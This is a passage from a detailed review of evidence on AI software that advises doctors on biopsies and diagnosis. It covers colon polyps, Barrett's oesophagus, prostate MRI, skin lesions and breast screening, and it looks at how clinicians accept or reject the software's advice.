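Lagström and colleagues note that endoscopists already leave some polyps in place when a patient has several tiny hyperplastic polyps in the rectosigmoid. Formal adoption is rare, though. Gibiino and colleagues report that even American and European academic centres hardly use resect-and-discard, although optical diagnosis there has met the societies' thresholds for setting follow-up dates.

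Endoscopists mention fear of a wrong diagnosis more than any other obstacle, according to Healio. Gibiino and colleagues also report a fear that a patient will later claim that a cancer began in a discarded polyp. That fear is understandable even if the risk is tiny, because the health service saves the £38 while the endoscopist has no laboratory report to point to if something goes wrong. Some patients are also reluctant to have a polyp left or discarded without a test.

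European and American guidelines on removing polyps allow resect-and-discard, but those on follow-up do not mention it. An endoscopist who is unsure when to schedule the next colonoscopy may choose the earliest recommended date, and the extra colonoscopies can cancel out the saving on laboratory fees. Gibiino and colleagues also think optical diagnosis requires too much training and monitoring for large-scale use at present.

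England's bowel cancer screening programme adopted resect-and-discard after the DISCARD3 study, in which endoscopists' high-confidence diagnoses met international accuracy thresholds, according to the British Society of Gastroenterology (BSG). NHS England's *Optical Diagnosis with Resect & Discard Guidance* (2024) requires endoscopists to gain and renew accreditation, and allows them to discard only diminutive polyps that meet strict criteria. The programme relies on specially trained endoscopists to make the diagnosis, while NICE still restricts polyp characterisation software to research use.

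Because no laboratory test will catch mistakes, clinics using either strategy need independent reviewers to check images or video of the polyps, as *Diagnostic performance and agreement of auditors* argues and European guidelines recommend. But the paper notes that no one has settled how to run such an audit, or how closely the reviewers' diagnoses would match a pathologist's.

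## How well does AI guide biopsies in other organs?

In the oesophagus, prostate, skin and breast, software mainly advises doctors on whether and where to take tissue. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which doctors read recorded videos or scans. In these studies, the software usually makes doctors slightly more accurate, and less experienced doctors tend to gain the most. The evidence is stronger for breast screening, because a randomised trial followed more than 100,000 women long enough to count the cancers that screening missed.

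### Barrett's oesophagus: where to aim the forceps

In Barrett's oesophagus, tissue resembling the lining of the bowel replaces the normal lining of the lower gullet. This tissue rarely becomes cancer, but the risk rises once dysplasia appears, so patients have regular endoscopies to look for it. Early growths are often flat and faint. *Influence of artificial intelligence on the diagnostic performance of endoscopists* (Meinikheim, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that endoscopists miss more than 20% of the dysplasia and early cancer in these patients.

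The endoscopist samples anything that looks abnormal. Veeva's *Real life prospective evaluation of computer aided detection (CAD) of Barrett's neoplasia* explains that changing cells are not always visible, so the endoscopist also samples each quarter of the gullet's circumference at fixed intervals. The usual schedule, the Seattle protocol, sets the interval at 2 cm, so a 4 cm segment yields about eight samples. Detection software marks suspicious areas to help the endoscopist aim. A false alarm usually leads to one more small sample. Missing an early cancer is more serious, especially if the endoscopist has stopped taking the fixed-interval samples.

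A British study of 2,013 examinations, none of which used AI, suggests that seeing a lesion matters more for finding dysplasia in Barrett's oesophagus than following the Seattle protocol's biopsy schedule. *Dedicated Endoscopy for Barrett's Oesophagus With Higher Dysplasia Yield* (Gamakaranage, Britton and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary services with dedicated ones, whose endoscopists had extra training or supervision in Barrett's. The dedicated services found dysplasia or cancer in 6.9% of examinations and the ordinary ones in 2.8%. The odds of finding either were almost seven times as high when endoscopists had recorded a visible lesion, and about half as high when they had followed the Seattle protocol.

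An endoscopist who has just sampled an obvious lesion may skip the remaining fixed-interval samples, so that last result doesn't mean those samples do harm. But the study does support the idea behind the software, that endoscopists would find more dysplasia if they recognised more lesions.

According to the 2026 review *Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett's Esophagus*, an American society's thresholds for replacing fixed-interval biopsies are a sensitivity of at least 90%, a specificity of at least 80% and a negative predictive value of at least 98% for severe dysplasia and cancer.

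### The video trial

Meinikheim and colleagues tested software on 96 videos from 72 patients at a German hospital. Of the videos, 51 showed dysplasia or early cancer. Twenty-two endoscopists from 12 centres, six of them experts in Barrett's oesophagus, watched each video twice, once with the software and once without. They decided whether it showed a growth and, if so, marked one spot for a biopsy. A diagnosis counted as correct only if the spot was also right.

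The researchers randomly assigned half of the videos to each viewing order. The order made a large difference to the non-experts:

| Viewing order | First look | Second look |
|---|---|---|
| Software off, then on | Sensitivity 69.8%, specificity 67.3% | Sensitivity 78.0%, specificity 72.7% |
| Software on, then off | Sensitivity 73.1%, specificity 61.1% | Sensitivity 73.1%, specificity 60.3% |

The gain in the first row is the trial's main result, and it was largest among endoscopists in private practice, whose sensitivity rose from 62.0% to 74.7%. But these endoscopists were also seeing the video for a second time. The benefit disappears when only first looks are compared. Non-experts were right about 68.6% of videos without the software and 67.5% with it. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two figures come from different videos.

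One possible explanation is that the software helps more as a second opinion, after the endoscopist has formed a view. The larger study *A deep learning system for detection of early Barrett's neoplasia* (2023), which tested a different system, is consistent with that. Its 112 endoscopists judged the cases first unaided and then, six weeks later, with AI. Their sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% on videos and from 74% to 88% on still images. The six-week gap makes memory a less likely cause of the improvement.

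The experts' performance in the German trial barely changed with the software. Their sensitivity was 83.3% without it and 85.0% with it, and their specificity stayed between 58% and 59%. The software alone had a sensitivity of 92.2% and a specificity of 68.9%, both higher than either group of endoscopists achieved with its help. That sensitivity slightly overstates how well the software located growths, because in 8 of the 47 videos that it correctly classified as showing one, its mark did not stay on the lesion for three seconds. If those eight were counted as misses, its sensitivity would be 76%.

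### What happened to the endoscopists' confidence

Endoscopists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 0 to 9, and Meinikheim and colleagues counted 5 or more as high. Endoscopists had high confidence in 63.2% of diagnoses without the software and 70.5% with it. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed the same trial further in *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* and found that when endoscopists took a second look without the software, their confidence fell but their accuracy did not.

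Endoscopists' confidence was also a poor guide to whether the advice had helped. They changed 122 diagnoses after seeing the software's output, 91 from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. Their average confidence rose from 3.4 to 4.2 when they corrected a diagnosis and from 2.8 to 3.8 when they introduced an error. The second rise is based on only 31 cases and could be due to chance, but there is no sign that confidence fell when endoscopists changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

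In 165 of 1,034 decisions (16%), the endoscopist's final diagnosis was wrong although the software's was right. When asked why, endoscopists often could give no reason beyond a feeling that the advice was wrong. By Roser and colleagues' figures, always following the software would have given 85% correct diagnoses, about 11 percentage points more than the endoscopists' 74%. Roser and colleagues suggest a larger gain of about 16%, but that does not subtract the 55 cases that endoscopists got right when the software was wrong.

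Even that applies only to this set of videos, more than half of which showed a growth. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have dysplasia or cancer, which is close to the British figures, and the software performs as it did in the trial. It would flag 46 of the 50, along with about 295 of the 950 others. Only about one alert in seven would be correct. If each false alarm led to one extra sample, this might be acceptable, but endoscopists who see six false alarms for every real growth may also start to ignore the alerts.

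### Barrett's software in live patients

Only three small studies, with 20, 14 and 30 patients, have tested such software during live endoscopy, according to *Advances in the Diagnosis of Barrett's Esophagus*. The largest and most recent is *The use of a real-time computer-aided detection system for visible lesions* (2024), in which 15 patients had a visible lesion and 15 did not. The software detected every lesion, but with so few lesions, its true sensitivity could be below 80%.

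During the first slow withdrawal of the camera, the software marked something in 13 of the 15 patients without a lesion. In seven of them the mark persisted on closer inspection, so specificity was 53%. That is far below the 84 to 86% reported in pooled studies of mostly recorded images, and below the 80% needed to replace fixed-interval sampling. A British trial at four NHS trusts should give a better estimate but has no results yet.

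Picture quality is one reason to expect worse results in ordinary clinics. General endoscopists in community hospitals do most of the surveillance, but developers have mostly trained and tested their software on footage from experts. Jong, van Eijck van Heslinga and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this in *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia* by adding varied video frames to the training images and simulating the sharpness and contrast settings of different hospitals' equipment.

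On expert videos, the new version had a sensitivity of 96% and the old one 87%, and both had a specificity of around 73%. On low-quality frames, such as blurred pictures or those of a poorly cleaned gullet, the new version's sensitivity was 78% and the old one's 61%. This improvement is large, but the new version still missed 22% of growths in poor pictures, so it can't replace fixed-interval samples in clinics where such pictures are common. Jong and colleagues tested the software alone, so its effect on endoscopists' decisions is unknown.

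Evidence from the stomach suggests that good results on video may not carry over to patients. AGA's *AI system offers no benefit in upper endoscopy, study finds* describes a randomised trial in 29,514 patients at 24 Chinese hospitals. The software reduced blind spots, and endoscopists spent longer inspecting. But detection of stomach growths did not increase significantly once a central group of pathologists had reviewed the samples.

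### Prostate: whether to use the needle, and where

A man with a raised blood level of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer, usually has an MRI scan. A radiologist scores suspicious areas from 1 to 5 on the PI-RADS scale. Men with a score of 3 or more are usually candidates for biopsy, and the scan shows the urologist where to aim. Software can score the same scan and map the suspicious areas.

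Missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies are both serious errors in prostate care. A missed significant cancer (Gleason grade group 2 or higher) can spread before the next examination. An unnecessary prostate biopsy is more unpleasant than having an extra tissue sample taken during an endoscopy, and it may find a grade group 1 cancer that would never have caused harm but leads to years of monitoring or treatment.

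The 2024 PI-CAI study compared software trained on 9,207 prostate MRI examinations with 62 radiologists on 400 other examinations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.91 and the radiologists averaged 0.86. When set to match the radiologists' sensitivity of 89.4%, the software raised 50.4% fewer false alarms, according to The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI*.

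The software had no such advantage in a second comparison, against the readings that hospitals had originally made for 1,000 patients. At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, specificity was 68.9% for the software and 69.0% for the hospitals. The hospital radiologists had the patient's history and could consult colleagues, whereas those in the experiment worked alone on an online platform.

### Radiologists with the software

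In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (2025), Twilt, Saha and colleagues then gave radiologists software that combined the five best PI-CAI systems. They recruited 61 readers, including 18 trainees, from 17 countries. Each reader assessed 60 examinations with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The examinations came from 360 men, of whom 122 had significant cancer.

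With the software, sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Among the 360 men, that is about three more significant cancers found and ten fewer false alarms. The number of insignificant cancers stayed at 35. On the scale from 0.5 to 1, the readers' average rose from 0.882 to 0.916, while the software alone reached 0.947. Non-experts gained about three times as much as experts on this scale, and with the software they did better than experts without it.

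These net gains were small even though 608 of 3,660 assessments (17%) crossed the usual threshold for a biopsy between the two readings, 278 upwards and 330 downwards. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about 60% of these changes were improvements and 40% were mistakes. Some of the changes would have happened without the software, since radiologists do not always give the same scan the same score twice.

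The conditions also favoured the software. The scans came from the PI-CAI collection, on which it had already performed well, and most came from one manufacturer's machines. Nobody acted on the software's readings. Some men with clear scans never had a biopsy, so the researchers relied on at least three years of follow-up to rule out cancer in them.

*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* (2026) found no benefit from commercial AI software. Six readers assessed 100 patients, with an average score of 0.86 without the software and 0.87 with it. Sensitivity was 89% without the software and 87% with it, and specificity did not change. Only 26 of the patients had significant cancer, so a gain as small as the one Twilt and colleagues measured would mean less than one extra cancer found per reader. The study can't rule out a gain that small, but it makes a large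 one from this product unlikely.

### Biopsies avoided and cancers missed

The relevant measure for a patient is how many biopsies the software could prevent for each cancer it misses. In *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency*, Sushentsev, Arya and colleagues (2026) estimated this for 252 men from six British centres. Doctors had sent 137 of the men for biopsy and found significant cancer in 79. The researchers then calculated which men their system would have sent.

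At one setting, the system would have avoided 28 of the 137 biopsies and missed one significant cancer. At a stricter setting, it would have missed four, and the published ratios imply that it would have avoided about 46 biopsies. The stricter setting would therefore spare about 18 more men a biopsy but miss three more significant cancers. Many doctors would accept the first setting but not the stricter one.

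The system combines the software's reading with the radiologist's PI-RADS score and the PSA level relative to prostate size. Part of the benefit may come from using the last two consistently, which doctors could do without AI. The comparison is also retrospective, so it assumes that doctors would have followed every recommendation.

Prospective evidence is only beginning to appear. In a Norwegian study, *Prospective validation of an AI software for detecting clinically significant prostate cancer* (2026), doctors took samples from every area that either an expert radiologist or the software had marked. This is a fairer test than using old biopsies, because doctors aimed those at areas that radiologists had found suspicious. Among 76 men, the software scored 0.90 and the radiologist 0.86. At the radiologist's sensitivity of 92%, the software's specificity was 68% and the radiologist's was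 57%.

Either difference could be due to chance, and the researchers chose the software's threshold after seeing the results. The software also failed to process 7% of scans. PARADIGM, an international trial led from London, will use a similar design with 500 men, according to *International study assesses AI for prostate cancer MRI interpretation*. The trial has not yet reported results.

### Skin: whom to refer

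A family doctor who sees a suspicious mole decides whether to take a biopsy, refer the patient to a dermatologist or wait. The most serious error is to miss a melanoma, because melanoma can spread early. False alarms also matter, because harmless moles are so common that a tool with low specificity can fill a dermatologist's clinic with unnecessary referrals.

DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light into the skin and analyses how the light scatters. It displays either "monitor" or "investigate further". In DERM-SUCCESS, the main study behind its American authorisation, the device had a sensitivity of 95.5% on 1,579 lesions, compared with 83% for the primary care doctors. Its specificity was only 20.7%, meaning that it displayed "investigate further" for about four in five harmless lesions. Only about one in six "investigate further" results was a cancer.

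In a companion study, 108 doctors judged lesions from photographs and case details. With the device's result, they missed 9% of cancers instead of 18%, but they also referred more harmless lesions. A doctor could achieve part of that benefit by referring more patients. To show that the device adds information, a study would have to compare it with doctors who refer equally often.

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, classifies magnified photographs of lesions that family doctors have already referred urgently. Hospitals can use it to discharge patients whose lesions look harmless, so a missed cancer may never reach a dermatologist, much as an adenoma left in the bowel never reaches a pathologist. NICE allowed English hospitals to use DERM for three years from 2025 while they collect more evidence. It thought DERM might roughly halve the number of urgent referrals that dermatologists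 have to see, but noted a shortage of evidence on black and brown skin.

That shortage is serious. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, tested three earlier algorithms on 656 images with known biopsy results. The algorithms scored between 0.61 and 0.72 on the lightest skin and between 0.50 and 0.57, close to chance, on the darkest. Neither DermaSensor nor DERM was among them, so the figures don't apply directly to either. The American regulator required further testing of DermaSensor because the studies had included few melanomas in patients from some groups. Melanoma is rarer on dark skin, so a study needs many more patients to measure sensitivity there, and a figure for overall sensitivity can hide a poor result on dark skin.

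### Breast: whom to recall

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, which may include a biopsy. The more serious error is to miss an interval cancer, one that causes symptoms before the next screening. Unnecessary recalls cause anxiety and some needless biopsies.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with software that scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scoring up to 9 and two read those scoring 10, with suspicious areas marked on the image. Radiologists still made every decision, but the software determined how many of them read each mammogram.

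Radiologists found 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, in groups of almost equal size. They recalled 2.1% of women with it and 1.9% without, and nearly all the additional recalls were cancer. They also did 44% fewer readings with the software. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, include 82 interval cancers over two years in the software group and 93 in the other. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

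The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the software was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The benefit might also be smaller than it looks, because radiologists found 76 more cancers with the software, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the others would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, and some might never have caused symptoms. Still, finding a cancer two years earlier can make treatment easier. The trial used a single product in one part of Sweden, so results may differ with other products or in other countries.

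Software that reads ultrasound bears more directly on biopsy, because doctors often use ultrasound to decide whether to sample a lump. Shen, Shamout and colleagues (2021) compared their software with ten radiologists in *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound exams*. Combining each radiologist's score with the software's reduced the number of biopsies by 27.8% without lowering sensitivity. But the researchers combined the scores by calculation. A radiologist who sees the software's score may give it more or less weight, so the reduction in practice could be quite different.

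### Which findings from colonoscopy carry over

| Organ | Decision, and who usually makes it | Most costly error | Main result beside clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus | Where to sample: endoscopist | Early cancer not sampled | Non-experts' sensitivity 69.8% alone, 78.0% on a second look with software |
| Prostate | Whether and where to sample: radiologist and urologist | Significant cancer missed | Sensitivity 94.3% alone, 96.8% with software; specificity 46.7% and 50.1% |
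| Skin | Whether to refer or sample: family doctor | Melanoma missed | DermaSensor's sensitivity 95.5%, doctors' 83%; device's specificity 20.7% |
| Breast | Whom to recall: two radiologists | Cancer missed at screening | Sensitivity 73.8% with double reading, 80.5% with software; specificity 98.5% for both |

How well AI appears to perform depends on the comparison as much in these organs as it does for polyps. Prostate software outperformed radiologists in an experiment but only equalled them in routine practice, just as characterisation software appears best when compared with weak endoscopists. The mix of patients also matters, as it did for the Barrett's alerts.

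Doctors using software did worse than the software alone on the Barrett's videos and the prostate scans, but endoscopists in Montreal who used characterisation software recognised more adenomas than the software did. Whether doctors lose accuracy by overruling the software therefore depends on the product and on what information they have that the software lacks, such as the location of a polyp.

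Colonoscopy still lacks a randomised comparison like MASAI, which includes the cancers that appeared later. MASAI's result can't be transferred to the bowel, because its additional findings were cancers, while most of those in colonoscopy trials were tiny adenomas, few of which would ever have become dangerous.

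## Do doctors follow good advice and resist bad advice?

Doctors are more likely to follow software when it is right than when it is wrong, but they reject a lot of good advice. In two experiments, endoscopists ignored correct advice more often than they made a new mistake by following wrong advice.

Over-reliance, which researchers often call automation bias, means following the software when it is wrong. Under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. A doctor who becomes more sceptical of all advice will over-rely less but under-rely more. Suppose an endoscopist disagrees with the software about 100 polyps, and the software is right about 60 of them. Always following it gives 60 correct diagnoses, never following it gives 40, and tossing a coin each time gives about 50. To get more than 60 right, the endoscopist has to recognise when the software is wrong.

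### An experiment with 504 videos

Reverberi and colleagues tested whether endoscopists can follow GI Genius's advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. They recruited 10 experts with at least five years' experience of colonoscopy and 11 non-experts who had done fewer than 500 examinations. Each endoscopist watched 504 clips of growths filmed during real colonoscopies. In the first session, a green box marked the growth but the software gave no label. In the second, at least two weeks later, they watched the same clips with the label. They gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence each time, and nobody told them whether they were right.

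Correct labels had a stronger effect on diagnoses than wrong ones. A correct label multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while a wrong label divided them by 1.85. For example, an endoscopist who diagnoses 75% of polyps correctly has odds of 3 to 1. Correct labels would raise these to about 10 to 1, or 91%, and wrong labels would lower them to about 1.6 to 1, or 62%.

The researchers asked endoscopists how confident the software seemed, to find out how they chose which labels to follow. GI Genius displays no confidence score, but the endoscopists took a steady label to mean high confidence and frequent "no prediction" messages to mean low confidence.

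| How confident the software seemed | Labels that were correct | Disagreements in which the endoscopist switched to the software's label |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 66.7% | 27.8% |
| Low | 71.8% | 43.8% |
| High | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| Very high | 90.9% | 88.8% |

These cues were useful because labels that seemed more confident were more often correct, but about 9% of the labels that seemed most confident were wrong. Endoscopists rated the software's apparent confidence in the same session as they gave their own diagnosis, so some may have rated it higher because they agreed with the label.

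Their own confidence had less effect. They switched in 74% of disagreements when they had low confidence in their first diagnosis, and in 60% when they had very high confidence.

The software helped non-experts more than experts, multiplying their odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.61 overall, compared with 1.15 for experts. Non-experts using the software did about as well as experts without it. Wrong labels harmed experts more, dividing their odds by about 2.2, compared with 1.6 for non-experts. Reverberi and colleagues attribute this to caution, because experts were more willing to accept a wrong "adenoma" label, which is the less dangerous mistake.

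### Did the pair beat both members?

Reverberi and colleagues conclude that endoscopists using the software outperformed both endoscopists working alone and the software alone. With the software, the endoscopists' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%, or about 17 more correct diagnoses per endoscopist. The paper wrongly describes this gain as seven correct diagnoses for every five without the software, because it treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of counts.

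Whether 80.2% is higher than the software's accuracy depends on how unclear answers are scored. On average, endoscopists found the software's output uncertain, or did not notice it, for 71 of the 504 clips. The software's accuracy was 72.9% if these clips count as errors and 84.9% if they are excluded. When a program read the labels instead of the endoscopists, its accuracy was 79.3% and 84.5%, respectively.

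The endoscopists' accuracy was 80.2% with their "uncertain" answers counted as errors. Scored the same way, the software alone reached 72.9% or 79.3%, so the endoscopists and software together did better. But the endoscopists answered "uncertain" only 2% of the time, and without those answers their accuracy was about 82%, below the software's 84.9%.

A more practical comparison is a simple rule in which endoscopists accept every clear label from the software and diagnose the remaining 14% of clips themselves. By a rough calculation, they would have matched their actual accuracy if they had diagnosed only about half of these clips correctly. These clips were probably harder than average, but even the endoscopists' least confident diagnoses in the first session were right 64% of the time. So their judgement about when to trust the software may have been no better than this rule.

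The order of the sessions is another problem. Every endoscopist saw the clips without labels first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Practice could also make endoscopists look better at spotting wrong labels than they were. Suppose that right and wrong labels influenced endoscopists equally, changing the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 2.54, and that practice alone multiplied those odds by 1.37. Correct labels would then appear to multiply the odds by 3.48 and wrong ones to divide them by 1.85, the same figures the researchers found.

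The endoscopists got no feedback, so practice probably did not help that much. But the experiment can't rule it out, and a random order would have made the result more convincing. One author worked for Cosmo, the developer of GI Genius. The researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data, which left less room to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

### Good advice ignored

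Endoscopists in a later experiment were much less willing to change their minds. In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, Van der Zander and colleagues (2024) asked 23 endoscopists to diagnose 60 polyps as benign or premalignant. Immediately after each diagnosis, the endoscopist saw the polyp again with the software's prediction and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6%.

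The endoscopists initially disagreed with the software 501 times and switched to its prediction in 183 of those cases (36.5%). The researchers call trust appropriate when an endoscopist follows a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one, which happened in 244 disagreements (48.7%). Deciding by coin toss would have produced about 50%, although the researchers describe appropriate trust as common.

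By a rough estimate from the published figures, endoscopists also rejected correct predictions more often than they adopted wrong ones. If they changed their answers only when they disagreed with the software, they adopted about 142 correct predictions and rejected about 216, so they accepted about 40% of the good advice. They adopted about 41 wrong predictions and rejected about 102, so they resisted about 71% of the bad advice. Following every prediction would have given an accuracy of about 85%.

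In Reverberi and colleagues' experiment, endoscopists switched in about 69% of disagreements with the AI. Timing may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Van der Zander and colleagues' endoscopists had just committed to an answer, while Reverberi and colleagues' endoscopists saw the AI's label while judging a clip they had last seen weeks earlier. Some of them would probably have changed their diagnosis on a second viewing even without the label.

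Doctors also under-relied on AI advice more often than they over-relied on it when judging whether a growth was already cancerous. Thijssen, Schreuder and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the trust in artificial intelligence by endoscopists for the optical diagnosis*, showed 78 endoscopists 35 videos twice, the second time with a diagnosis supposedly from AI. The researchers had simulated this advice, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. In 10.7% of cases, endoscopists kept a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice, and in 4.7% they abandoned a correct diagnosis after wrong advice.

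Endoscopists who saw many early cancers, or who used several advanced removal techniques, were less likely to be misled. Overall diagnostic accuracy rose from 71.4% to 73.7% after the advice, but the share of correct treatment choices did not improve (67.6% before and 66.8% after).

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten datasets. These included Reverberi and colleagues' data, two skin cancer studies, and non-medical tasks such as spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted correct advice in 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%.

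At these rates, a doctor using software can do no better than the software alone. Suppose an endoscopist is right about 75% of polyps and the software about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 100 polyps, both diagnose about 60 correctly. For about 15 others, only the endoscopist is right, and the endoscopist keeps the correct diagnosis for 12 of them. For the 20 or so where only the software is right, the endoscopist accepts its advice for 7. Together they get about 79 right, one fewer than the software alone.

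This may be why endoscopists who saw the software's labels did no better than the labels alone in the Montreal trial that MDedge covered.

### Accepted and rejected labels in real colonoscopies

The answers in these experiments did not affect whether anyone removed a polyp. Dubois, Jalal and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, analysed 754 polyps smaller than 10 mm from real colonoscopies in Montreal. The software labelled each polyp neoplastic or hyperplastic, and the endoscopist accepted the label or gave a different diagnosis before removing the polyp.

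The "neoplastic" labels that endoscopists accepted were correct 89.1% of the time, compared with only 68.7% for the "hyperplastic" labels they accepted. The second figure is worrying because a "hyperplastic" label could lead an endoscopist to leave a polyp in place. However, the polyps came from the whole colon, and accepted "hyperplastic" labels would probably be wrong less often in the rectosigmoid, where hyperplastic polyps are more common.

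Both figures depend on how often the software was wrong and how well endoscopists caught its mistakes. They can't show whether endoscopists rejected the right labels, but they show that endoscopists missed many errors.

Endoscopists also introduced errors by rejecting correct labels. They called the polyp a sessile serrated lesion (SSL) in 29.5% of cases after rejecting a correct "hyperplastic" label and in 23.4% of cases after rejecting a correct "neoplastic" label. Dubois and colleagues consider this bias clinically safe but point out that it can lead to unnecessary follow-up colonoscopies. The software offered no SSL label, so endoscopists who suspected an SSL had to overrule the software.

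### Automation bias among pathologists

Wrong advice can mislead pathologists too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked unaided and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. In each round, they had only 10 seconds per image for half of the images.

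The AI made substantial errors on about half the images, but its advice still reduced the average error in the estimates, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

AI advice can improve the average estimate while causing more wrong decisions than it prevents. One form of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. Participants moved across the threshold to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 cases this corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one.

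Those 38 cases are the 7% rate of automation bias that the researchers report. The rate is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the risk when it was wrong must have been higher. However, some participants might have made the same change on a second reading without advice, and no comparison group repeated the task unaided.

These reversals were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 in each condition. But the resulting estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, by 27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4 without it. Participants also gave the AI's estimate slightly more weight when they were short of time. More experienced participants relied on it less. Endoscopists are often short of time during a procedure too, although a colonoscopy has no fixed countdown.

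### Two opinions from one picture

Doctors can also make mistakes by giving advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

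The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, while clinical history did. The radiologists did move their answers towards the AI's predictions. They became more accurate when the AI was very confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues modelled the radiologists' decisions and identified two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as independent evidence, although both they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Treating related evidence as independent can make advice harmful, but the researchers show mathematically that underweighting alone could not, since even a little of the extra information would help.

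Suppose adenomas and harmless polyps are equally common, and an endoscopist judges from the surface pattern that a polyp is 80% likely to be harmless, which is odds of 4 to 1. The software gives the same odds. If the two judgements are independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the software responded to the same pattern in the same picture, its agreement adds no information and the probability is still 80%. The correct figure is usually between 80% and 94%.

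Professional societies allow endoscopists to skip laboratory testing of a polyp only when they make the optical diagnosis with high confidence. If agreement with the software makes endoscopists too confident, more doubtful polyps will go untested. Reverberi and colleagues' results are reassuring on this point. The number of very-high-confidence diagnoses rose from 2,241 without the software's labels to 3,094 with them, and their accuracy rose from 85.3% to 88.2%.

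Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. They also estimate that many more cases would benefit from using both if radiologists combined the information properly, so training and better displays are worth testing.

### Which displays help?

Showing how confident the software is could help doctors judge when to follow its advice, but the evidence is mixed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), a study of whether accurate confidence scores change decisions, also reviews earlier experiments. In one of them, scores helped people match their trust to the software's accuracy but did not by themselves improve the decisions people made with it. Another found that exaggerating the software's confidence could make people more accurate. This makes sense if people usually give good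 advice too little weight, but doing so in a medical device would be dangerous because it would also make wrong labels more persuasive.

In part of their study, van der Zander and colleagues varied whether endoscopists saw a confidence score from 0 (benign) to 100 (premalignant) with the software's prediction. Adding the score made endoscopists less likely to follow the software, except when the score was above 60. A score near 0 is a confident prediction that the polyp is benign, but some endoscopists may have mistaken it for doubt. They may also have been reluctant to rely on software to tell them a polyp was benign. A display that gave the label and its probability separately, such as "benign, 95%", would avoid the misreading of low scores.

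The endoscopists also followed predictions more often when they could choose whether to see them. Those who asked for advice were probably less sure of their own diagnosis, so this does not show that making advice optional improves accuracy.

Withholding uncertain predictions may work better than displaying them with a low confidence score. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did worse when they saw uncertain predictions, which supports GI Genius's use of "no prediction". But withholding predictions helps only if the ones the software rates as uncertain are the ones it gets wrong.

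Explanations have not reliably helped either. Berger and colleagues compared advice with and without explanations in four datasets and found that explanations did not clearly improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice.

Detection software raises a different design problem, because a false alarm can distract an endoscopist even if they don't believe it. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) tracked endoscopists' eyes during recorded and live procedures. False boxes often drew their gaze, and the distraction lasted well after the box disappeared. Most of GI Genius's false alarms last less than half a second, but counting only that time underestimates how much they distract endoscopists.

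### Should the advice come later?

Delaying the advice until doctors have formed their own opinion might protect them from copying a wrong label, but it might also make them more attached to a wrong first answer. The evidence so far is mixed. In the Barrett's video trial, non-experts improved when they received the software's advice on a second look, though practice may explain some of the gain. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that doctors benefited more when they saw the case and the advice together than when they made a judgement first. The studies differed in many other ways, so timing may not be the cause.

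The FAIR study should provide a more direct test in colonoscopy. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Optical Diagnosis of Neoplasia Using Artificial Intelligence (FAIR)* describes a plan to show 70 endoscopists a set of 100 15-second videos of diminutive polyps. The researchers will randomly assign the endoscopists to see GI Genius's advice throughout each video or only in the last three seconds. They hope the delay will encourage endoscopists to assess the advice critically and so reduce under-reliance.

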